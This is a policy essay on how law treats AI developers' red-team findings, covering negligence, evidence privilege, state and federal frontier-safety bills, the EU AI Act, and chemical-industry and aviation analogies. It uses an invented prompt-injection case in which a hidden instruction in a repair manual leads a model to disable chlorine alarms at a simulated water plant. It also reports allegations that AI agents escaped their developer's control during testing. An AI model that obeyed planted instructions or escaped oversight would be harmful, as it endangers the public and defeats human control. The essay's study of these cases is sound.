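When a developer tests its own model, it creates a record of the model's faults. The law can keep that record out of court, reward the developer for making it, or let injured people use it as evidence. Legislators can also require testing, or stop states from requiring it. The rules described here have legal force, or would if legislators passed them, unlike the requests under Executive Order 14409.

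An invented case shows how they differ. Marlow, a frontier developer with annual revenue of $2 billion, plans to release a model in one week for engineers who maintain industrial equipment. Marlow's red team hides an instruction in a repair manual for a simulated water plant. In 12 of 40 attempts, the model obeys it, breaks into the plant's control system and switches off the alarms on the chlorine pumps. Fully fixing the model would take three weeks. Marlow can launch two weeks late, at a cost of $20 million, or launch on time with a filter that blocks most of these attacks.

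### How common practice becomes the expected standard

Suppose Marlow launches on time. Ten days later a criminal uses the same trick at a real plant in California, and escaping chlorine injures twelve people. The victims can sue Marlow for negligence even if no AI statute applies. They would have to show that Marlow owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused their injuries. Marlow would blame the criminal, but a court can hold a company responsible for failing to guard against a crime it could foresee, and Marlow's red team had already carried out this one in a simulation.

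Courts treat common practice among similar companies as good evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, but they recognize that a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after their crews missed weather warnings because neither boat had a working radio. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but a US appeals court still found the owner at fault because a radio was cheap and useful.

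Voluntary practice can become an expected standard in this way without legislation. Sixteen companies promised the White House that they would run red-team tests, and twelve have published safety frameworks. A frontier developer that skipped adversarial testing would now have trouble convincing a jury that skipping it was reasonable. What the standard requires after a failed test is less clear. Companies have usually added safeguards and launched anyway, so Marlow could argue that its filter was normal practice.

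Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tugboat opinion, later expressed reasonable care as a comparison. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand wrote that a precaution is required if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Waiting would have cost Marlow $20 million. Assuming an accident would cause $500 million in damage, Marlow should have waited if the chance of one in those two weeks was above 4%. Courts rarely do this calculation with real figures, but it shows why the red team's result matters. After the red team succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, Marlow could hardly claim to have thought an attack almost impossible. Not testing would have given Marlow little protection, because a court would ask what a reasonable developer would have found out.

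A company's own rules are evidence of what reasonable care requires, but they don't settle the question. Suppose Marlow's safety framework forbids a release if hidden text can trigger an attack on infrastructure in more than 1% of attempts. The injured people could show this rule to the jury, but the jury may decide that reasonable care required less. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), after a customer slipped on a wet floor, the trial judge told the jury to treat the store's manual as a sign of what ordinary care required. Indiana's supreme court ordered a new trial, partly because companies should be free to set themselves higher standards than the law requires.

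### Keeping test results out of court

Evidence rules give Marlow some protection, but mostly for what it does after the accident. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, nobody may use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that it would be taken as an admission of fault. California has a similar rule, but its supreme court has held that it does not apply to strict liability claims, where the injured person need not prove negligence.

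If Marlow installs a better filter the day after the accident, the injured people cannot use the new filter to prove negligence. They can use it for other purposes, such as rebutting Marlow's testimony that no better filter was possible. The red-team report has no such protection, because Marlow wrote it before anyone was hurt. Many courts also admit reports of investigations made after an accident, since a report is not itself a repair.

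Companies have asked judges to recognize a privilege for self-criticism, which would keep candid internal reviews secret. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington refused to order a hospital to hand over the minutes of staff meetings about a patient's care. It reasoned that doctors would stop speaking frankly if patients' lawyers could read what they said.

Other courts have been much less willing. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member wanted the minutes of safety meetings held before the accident, and a federal appeals court ordered the company to produce them. The court reasoned that companies would hold such meetings anyway because preventing accidents saves them money. That court covers California, where most frontier developers are based, and California's own courts have also declined to create the privilege. Marlow could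 have its lawyers commission the test and claim that its communications with them are confidential, but that would not protect the facts about how the model behaves, and the other side can run the same test.

Legislators can create a privilege that judges refuse to recognize. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results from regulators and applicants if it corrects the problems it finds. The lender loses this protection if it cites the results in its own defense. No federal statute gives AI developers the same protection for red-team results. If one did, Marlow could keep its report private only by fixing the problem, so it might lose the privilege if it launched with the weak filter. Without such a law, Marlow should assume that the injured people's lawyers will read the report.

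### A defense for finding one's own violation

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bars the state's attorney general from holding a company liable under the act for a violation that the company discovers through "adversarial testing or red-team testing". The same protection covers violations discovered through user feedback, or through an internal review if the company substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

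The clause does not require a company to fix the violation. A separate part of the act covers fixes, and it applies to every company, however the violation came to light. The attorney general must give written notice and wait 60 days before suing. The company avoids the lawsuit if, within that time, it fixes the violation, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent another. Otherwise it faces a fine of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have fixed, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each it could not. A continuing violation can bring a further fine of up to $40,000 a day.

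Marlow may never need this defense, because the act prohibits so little. Most of the bans that apply to private companies cover only intentional conduct, such as developing a system in order to encourage crime or to discriminate unlawfully, and Marlow never intended its model to attack water plants. The defense would matter more if, for example, a rogue employee had trained a hiring model to reject women and the red team had discovered it.

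Texas therefore does not require Marlow to do or publish anything a week before launch, and the attorney general cannot seek a fine over a system that nobody has deployed. If the attorney general later investigates, Marlow may have to describe the model's known limitations. The defense applies only to actions the state brings under this act, so it would not stop injured Texans from suing Marlow for negligence.

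### Limited liability in exchange for publication

Another approach protects developers from lawsuits if they publish safety documents. The main federal example, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, is still a proposal. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025. The bill covers AI products that "learned professionals", such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use in their work for clients. A developer that met certain conditions would be immune from civil lawsuits over the product's errors.

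A developer would have to publish a model card and a specification of how the model should behave, and tell professionals about known failures and proper uses. It could redact trade secrets, but not those related to safety. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure. A developer that acted recklessly or deliberately misled people would lose the immunity.

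The RISE Act would give Marlow a strong reason to tell engineers about the flaw. Marlow could warn them not to give the model any files from unknown sources, while keeping the exact words of the attack private. If an engineer ignored the warning and the model then damaged a client's pumps, the client could sue the engineer but probably not Marlow. If Marlow hid the result to protect its launch, it would probably lose the Act's immunity.

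The accident at the water plant is a harder case because a court would have to decide whether a model that follows a criminal's hidden instruction has made an "error" under the act. Marlow might also have been reckless to launch at all, since a warning does not help much if the company knows many users will miss it.

SB 3444, an Illinois bill introduced in 2026, would protect developers from liability for much larger disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. The developer would have to publish a safety framework and reports, and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Both bills reward publication more than safety. A developer that accurately described weak tests would still be protected, as long as it did not act recklessly.

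### Duties to publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes a duty instead of offering a reward. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the reasoning behind it. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government gains ways to check their claims. The evidence can then inform later laws.

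SB 53 applies to a company of Marlow's size, so launching with a 30% success rate would break the law as well as Marlow's own 1% rule. The maximum fine is $1 million, while waiting would cost $20 million. Marlow could also weaken the rule before launch and explain the change publicly, though a change made that week would look bad to a jury.

At launch, Marlow must publish a report that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so it could not write that its red team had found nothing serious. A red-team member who believed the launch would create a catastrophic danger could warn the authorities, and Marlow could not legally retaliate.

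The red team's finding is not a reportable incident under SB 53, because nobody has been hurt. The accident probably is reportable, because a model escaped its developer's control and caused injury. New York and Illinois passed similar laws, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table shows the main differences and draws on *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the state laws with a federal draft.

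| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Filings with the state about ownership | Not required | Required | Required |

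The Illinois audits would affect Marlow most, because an auditor could ask for the red team's records and compare them with the published report. In California, an omission might be discovered only through a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California can also use much older laws. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights the public shares. The factual claims resemble those of a negligence case, but the state is not suing for negligence. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June, does include two counts of negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state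 to sue OpenAI*.

California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments.

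The allegations about containment and monitoring are stronger than the one about removing safeguards. OpenAI had a good reason to remove safeguards, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. If a court treated their removal as wrong in itself, developers might run weaker tests. But a test without safeguards needs both containment and monitoring, and OpenAI was not using its monitoring software on these evaluations.

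The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. If other laboratories did have the same problem, that would be some evidence about common practice, but, as with the tugboats, it would not prove that the practice was good enough.

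California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits it made from them. The two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, each face a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each would pay at most $200,000. If it counted every misled customer, as California courts have sometimes done in other cases, a million customers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion each. An order to change its practices may matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than penalties of $200,000 per defendant.

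No court has yet ruled on these claims. If California wins, voluntary safety statements will carry more legal risk, because a company that promises careful monitoring could face a deception claim when its monitoring fails. Marlow could face such a claim if it had told customers that it repairs every serious flaw before release.

Companies' candid warnings can also be used as evidence against them. In November 2026, four nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint tries to show that the companies know the danger by quoting their leaders' predictions of disaster and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic had good reason to give that warning, because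 securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks.

### The European duty to test

The European Union's AI Act directly requires testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods and conduct and document adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

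These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. For Marlow, 3% of revenue is $60 million, three times the cost of waiting and sixty times California's maximum for one violation.

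Marlow must therefore reduce the risk before it launches in Europe, as well as record what its red team found. It would have to convince the Commission that a filter which stops most, but not all, of the attacks is enough. If the accident happened at a European plant, Marlow would also have to report it and describe its repairs.

Even here, much of the detail comes from voluntary practice. The act does not list specific tests, and "state of the art" refers to what good evaluators do at the time. A code of practice published in July 2025 supplies some of the missing detail. Companies may sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. A company that signs must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and may release the model only if the company judges the systemic risks acceptable. As in California, the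 company sets the criteria for that judgment in its own framework, but the Commission can challenge both the criteria and the company's compliance with them.

### Preemption and the bills in Congress

Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one, or remove them and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later drafts have combined a shorter, narrower ban with federal duties.

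The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model statute by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, would bar states for three years from imposing new obligations on developers concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or mandatory disclosure. The ban would cover only rules on how developers build, test or release models. In return, any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years would have to publish a safety framework with criteria for stopping training or release. The Federal Trade Commission could seek fines and court orders, but companies would have 30 days to correct minor technical defects.

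Marlow would not have to follow any state disclosure rule the ban covered, but if its spending reached the threshold, it would have to publish the conditions a model must meet before release. The 30-day allowance would apply to a missing appendix but not to a dangerous launch. Ball's statute would also leave negligence law in place, so the injured people could still sue. The court should then consider who could control the system that caused the harm. Marlow runs the model on its own servers and could have changed it, which would count against the company.

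The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier safety would be "federalized", although the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal version.

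Marlow would then have to publish a framework and a report at launch, and every six months a licensed private auditor would check whether it complied and whether its safeguards were adequate. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that, unlike the state laws, the draft can count an event as a critical safety incident even if it causes no actual harm. Marlow might therefore have to report a near miss, though it is unclear whether a flaw found in a simulation would count.

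The fine would be up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If Marlow broke the rules from its launch until it installed the repair two weeks later, it could owe $14 million. In California, it could owe $1 million if a court treated the whole period as one violation. For several breaches on a single day, the federal maximum could be lower than California's.

Obernolte turned the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill was still meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills passed House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that would create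 a duty of care for AI companies, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

By December the leading proposals no longer sought to override stronger state laws. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of their bill on November 19, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, and later released a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three proposals is law. The table uses the comparison in *The strongest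 AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test Marlow's model | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| Federal safety requirements | No binding standards | Approval before release | Binding standards |
| What could stop the launch | A government order blocking a dangerous model | Lack of approval | An order from the Commerce Secretary |

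Under the MONITOR Act, Marlow could not launch until the government approved the model, so a serious flaw found a week before launch would probably delay it even if Marlow didn't want to wait. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model even before Marlow's own staff could use it widely, and might find the flaw before the red team did. Under the FRONTIER Act, Marlow would have more freedom, but the government could still intervene.

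The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The twelve injured people might then have an easier case than under negligence law, if the final text did not require them to prove carelessness. The bill would also let the government limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, so regulators could forbid fully automated AI research.

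As Hashim and colleagues point out, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress had passed the act in early December 2026, Marlow would not have faced the routine testing rules until mid-2028. A developer releasing models as often as Anthropic released versions of Mythos in 2026 could release about seven more in that time.

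## Should voluntary practice be shielded from regulation?

As governments move toward binding rules, developers and some lawmakers argue that the law should protect what companies already do voluntarily. People often run together three separate claims when they argue for this:

- **No mandate:** lawmakers should not make the practices compulsory.
- **Protected findings:** courts and regulators should not use the results of a voluntary test against the company that ran it.
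- **Exemption:** lawmakers should spare companies that adopt the practices from certain other rules, or from liability for harm.

Marlow, the invented developer whose red team got its model to attack a simulated water plant, shows how these approaches differ. If testing were only voluntary, Marlow could have skipped it. If the law protected test findings, the twelve people injured at the real plant could still sue, but they could not show the jury the red team's report. If the law exempted companies that test, the injured people might not be able to sue at all.

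Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others without contradiction. A legislator could require red-team testing but keep the results out of court to encourage more honest tests. Another could leave testing voluntary and let juries see all the results.

Even the leading developers do not ask for all three. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyzes the blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published in June. The blueprint would require a government evaluation before release, and it rejects a blanket safe harbor for severe harms. However, the evaluators could not block a release, and a developer could launch if the evaluators missed their deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests. The current dispute is therefore about how much the law should leave to developers and what they should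 get in return for complying.

### Rules that go out of date

One argument against mandates is that testing methods change faster than rules. Singer and colleagues warn in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies. Khan cites a law Congress passed in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Changing a binding rule is also slow, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give its reasons.

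This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason not to require testing, because a law can name the hazard and leave the method open, as the European Union does. Lawmakers can also plan for updates. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), staff at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, wrote *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* on their own behalf to advise a California working group. They recommend scheduled reviews, a named body with the expertise to make changes, and a clause limiting how far that body can widen the law. The final draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, provided for almost no updates other than inflation adjustments.

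Waiting for better methods also has a drawback, because competition penalizes careful companies. If Marlow spends three weeks on a repair, its customers may go to a rival that would have launched without one. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives the example of a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious next to competitors' vehicles. A shared rule removes this disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not against developers in other countries.

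Singer and colleagues accept both sides of this problem, which they call an evidence dilemma. The "trust but verify" approach behind California's SB 53 is a middle position that requires disclosure but lets companies choose their methods. It depends on the government's ability to check what companies disclose, and California still has to strengthen the organizations that would do this.

### Tests that nobody learns from

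Another argument is that mandates turn tests into a formality. A company that has to run a red-team exercise might hire a weak team for an afternoon, file the report and learn nothing. Weil and Arnold share part of this concern and prefer liability to detailed rules, because such rules would require policymakers to pick the right precautions while good practice is still developing.

But a company can hire the same weak team to keep a voluntary pledge. An exemption could make box-ticking worse. Weil and Arnold warn that if companies escaped liability by publishing documents and passing outside checks, they would have much less reason to take any precaution that the rules did not list. They call such safe harbors a risky bet, because nobody yet knows how large the risks are or which precautions work. Under existing negligence law, a company can already present good practice as evidence of reasonable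 care. Weil and Arnold would keep this rule without adding a safe harbor, so that a jury could still consider whether the company should have done more.

Box-ticking is harder if someone outside the company can tell a good test from a bad one. Khan doubts that OpenAI's blueprint would make this possible. Under it, a developer would write its own framework and report and decide what to redact, and the yearly audit would check only whether the developer had followed its framework. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator and that an independent party rule on disputed redactions. Companies could then protect real secrets, but they would not have the final say on what counts as a secret.

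### Conflicting state rules

The case for exempting companies from state laws rests mainly on cost. Haykel (2025) summarizes it in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing the writers Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer. According to this argument, a single national rule would spare small companies high compliance costs and make the law's requirements clearer to everyone.

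OpenAI makes a version of this argument but, unlike those who want no state rules, supports matching state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that a patchwork of laws would divert money and staff from safety. But Lehane praises California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws and wants other states to copy their main elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. These laws would then serve as a national standard until Congress passes one.

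How much a patchwork of state rules burdens developers depends on how the rules differ. If one state gives Marlow 15 days to report an accident and another gives it 72 hours, Marlow can comply with both by reporting within 72 hours. It has a real problem only if one state requires what another forbids, or if states require the same information in different forms. Lehane is especially concerned about start-ups, but California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

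The cost argument also supports uniform rules, which could be strict or lenient. It doesn't justify removing state laws before a replacement exists. Haykel estimated that the ten-year ban on state AI rules that Congress considered in 2025 would probably have voided an Illinois law against discriminatory use of AI in hiring, without a federal law to replace it. Khan sees a similar danger in OpenAI's blueprint. If Congress overrode state laws before the federal testing center had working methods, neither system would function for a time. Developers would then be back to voluntary practices, which careless developers have the least reason to adopt.

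Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) therefore argues that Congress should override state law only for narrow functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risks, and only once federal standards are mandatory, the government has the final say over them, and independent assessors check compliance. It recommends that the government do the checking at first because few private assessors exist. It also argues that complying with the federal rules should create no immunity, no safe harbor and no presumption that a company was careful.

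### When a finding costs more than it saves

The argument for protecting findings is that companies will look less hard for flaws if the law punishes them for what they find. The federal court that kept a hospital's staff meetings secret in 1970 used this reasoning. A simple calculation shows when the argument would be right.

Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of finding a serious flaw. Repairing the flaw would save the company $30 million in expected liability, and the repair itself costs almost nothing. But the test also leaves a record. People whom the model harmed before the repair could use it in court, or a regulator could use it to justify a fine. Let *R* be the expected cost of that record, in millions of dollars. The test pays if

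0.1 × (30 − *R*) − 1 > 0, so *R* < 20

The table shows the result for different values of *R*, and for an exemption that removes most of the company's liability.

| Situation | Gain from finding and repairing a flaw | Expected gain from the test |
|---|---|---|
| The record costs nothing | $30 million | $2 million |
| The record costs $15 million | $15 million | $0.5 million |
| The record costs $25 million | $5 million | −$0.5 million |
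| The record costs $40 million | −$10 million | −$2 million |
| The record costs nothing, but an exemption removes 80% of liability | $6 million | −$0.4 million |

Keeping test findings out of court therefore encourages companies to test, whereas exempting them from liability discourages it, because they gain less from repairing a flaw and so less from finding it. In this example, an exemption that removed more than two thirds of liability would make the test a waste of money. Lawmakers could grant the exemption only to companies that test, but those companies would still have little financial reason to repair what they found.

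Lawmakers can also raise the cost of not testing. If skipping the test added $2 million to the company's expected liability or fines, testing would pay as long as the record cost less than $40 million. But whenever the record costs more than $30 million, each flaw the company finds leaves it worse off, so it would run the required test hoping to find nothing, or choose testers who were unlikely to find much. Companies are most likely to test only for show when the law requires a test and also punishes them for what the test finds, so a mandate may work better with some protection for findings.

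The company should be able to keep the record out of court only if it fixes the flaw promptly. Under that rule, it would gain $30 million from a finding that it fixed, and a finding it ignored would count against it. US law already gives lenders this kind of privilege when they test themselves for discrimination. People harmed before the repair would lose evidence, but a court could reduce this problem by letting them prove the same facts in other ways, such as by running the test themselves.

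These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often AI developers avoid tests for legal reasons. Some behavior suggests the effect is limited. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its old evaluations and published the break-ins it found, although no statute protected it. A company with a weaker reputation for safety might have chosen differently without outsiders knowing.

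A company's written policy can create the same problem as a test record. The draft that Weil and colleagues commented on seemed to protect whistleblowers only when a company had broken its own policies. In the same set of comments, Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. They would instead protect any employee who reasonably believes the public faces a substantial and specific danger, whatever the company's policy says. SB 53 gives this kind of protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also fines companies for departing from their own frameworks, so a developer that promises little has a lower risk of being fined. Minimum standards for the content of frameworks would reduce that advantage.

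### The chemical industry's voluntary program

The US chemical industry's trade association created a large self-regulation program called Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt six codes with more than 100 practices, covering matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes let companies set their own targets, as many AI safety frameworks do, and companies also graded their own progress.

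King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the program reduced pollution. They examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that federal law required facilities to report. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production, so that a large plant would not rate as dirtier just for being large.

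Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the program. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than other companies. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, this gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying the program did harm. But they found no evidence that it made members improve faster. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a company could have pointed to real progress that the program had not caused.

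The results also count partly against the claim that careless companies do not volunteer. Most chemical companies stayed out, but dirtier ones were overrepresented among those that joined. King and Lenox suggest that membership can make poor performers look like good ones as long as outsiders cannot tell them apart. Exempting AI developers that adopt a set of voluntary practices from regulation would give poor performers another reason to adopt them.

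A later study with more data found less favorable results for the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods intended to separate the program's effect from differences between those who joined and those who didn't. Plants whose owners took part produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of the usual decline.

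The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that the program prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Self-interest may explain the difference. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so the company has a reason to use what it learns from other members. Pollution mostly harms people outside the plant. If the same is true of AI, voluntary practice should work better against problems that hurt the developer, such as theft of its model weights or a chatbot that embarrasses it, than against harms to outsiders.

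The industry responded to the early criticism by saying it had replaced the program's old codes and added a security program with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). But Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that after Responsible Care introduced third-party certification in 2005, emissions from members' plants did not start falling faster relative to those from other plants. Outside certification may therefore achieve little by itself. The factory audits in Gujarat improved after the experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors and added rechecks.

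King and Lenox contrast the chemical program with one in the US nuclear power industry, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. The nuclear industry's association inspected its members, and a government regulator had the power to close a plant. The association twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that successful programs discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation. If so, a law that permanently ruled out regulation of AI could weaken the voluntary practices it was meant to protect.

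### Confidential reporting in aviation

US aviation combines binding safety rules with limited protection for people who report their mistakes. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how this developed. In 1974 an airliner crashed in the mountains of Virginia, killing 92 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded the next year with a program for reporting hazards, but pilots and other aviation workers distrusted an agency that could punish them. An earlier FAA program on near collisions had failed after the agency withdrew its promise of immunity.

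In 1976 NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, took over collecting incident reports, and their number rose about tenfold. NASA removed names before sharing what it learned, and the FAA agreed not to punish anyone involved in a reported incident, with exceptions such as crimes, accidents and gross negligence. People may have reported more because they trusted NASA, because they were promised immunity, or both, so the increase does not show how much each contributed.

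The reports led to some fixes. For example, two pilots reported that controllers near Las Vegas had directed them at 3,500 feet into an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA warned the FAA, which changed its procedures. Neither pilot had crashed, and an investigation that began only after an accident would have come too late to prevent it.

The FAA soon complained that the protection was too broad. It counted 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 that the immunity had blocked, compared with 324 that it completed. One airline had reportedly given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule. A congressman who examined the FAA's figures attributed about two thirds of the blocked cases to problems with the FAA's own procedures or equipment. In 1979 the two sides compromised, and protection now covers only the person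 who files the report.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the current terms. A pilot who breaks a rule avoids a fine or suspension by meeting four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

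The FAA may still record the violation. It cannot use the report as evidence, except in cases of crimes and accidents, but it can act on what it learns from other sources. On the three claims, aviation regulation partly protects what people report, gives them a small exemption from punishment, and keeps the safety rules compulsory.

People kept filing reports after narrower protection replaced blanket immunity. NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s and 106,087 in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*, though growth in air travel and easier filing may explain much of the increase. The number of reports does not measure how many accidents the program prevented. The FAA also cautions that the reports cover only a portion of all incidents and that some people may file them to reduce their own blame.

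A similar program, in which airline employees report violations to their employer and the FAA, shows that someone has to enforce the limits on which reports are accepted. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated after an FAA inspector complained that the program had accepted a report about a fatal accident. The audit, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), called the program a "missed opportunity". According to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*, the audit recommended clarifying which incidents to exclude and telling employees that the program was not an amnesty.

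### How AI differs

In AI, as in aviation, the people closest to the work often know about a danger before anyone is hurt. But aviation mainly protects individuals who made a mistake, while many proposals for AI would protect the company that decides whether to release the model and profits from the release. Protecting an engineer who reports a skipped test would be much closer to the aviation example than protecting the company that skipped it.

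The FAA can also learn about a violation from a witness or an air traffic controller, but an AI developer may hold the only evidence that a model misbehaved during a test. If the law made the developer's record secret, outsiders might have no other way to discover what happened. A confidential report to a regulator therefore seems better suited to AI than a rule that only keeps findings private.

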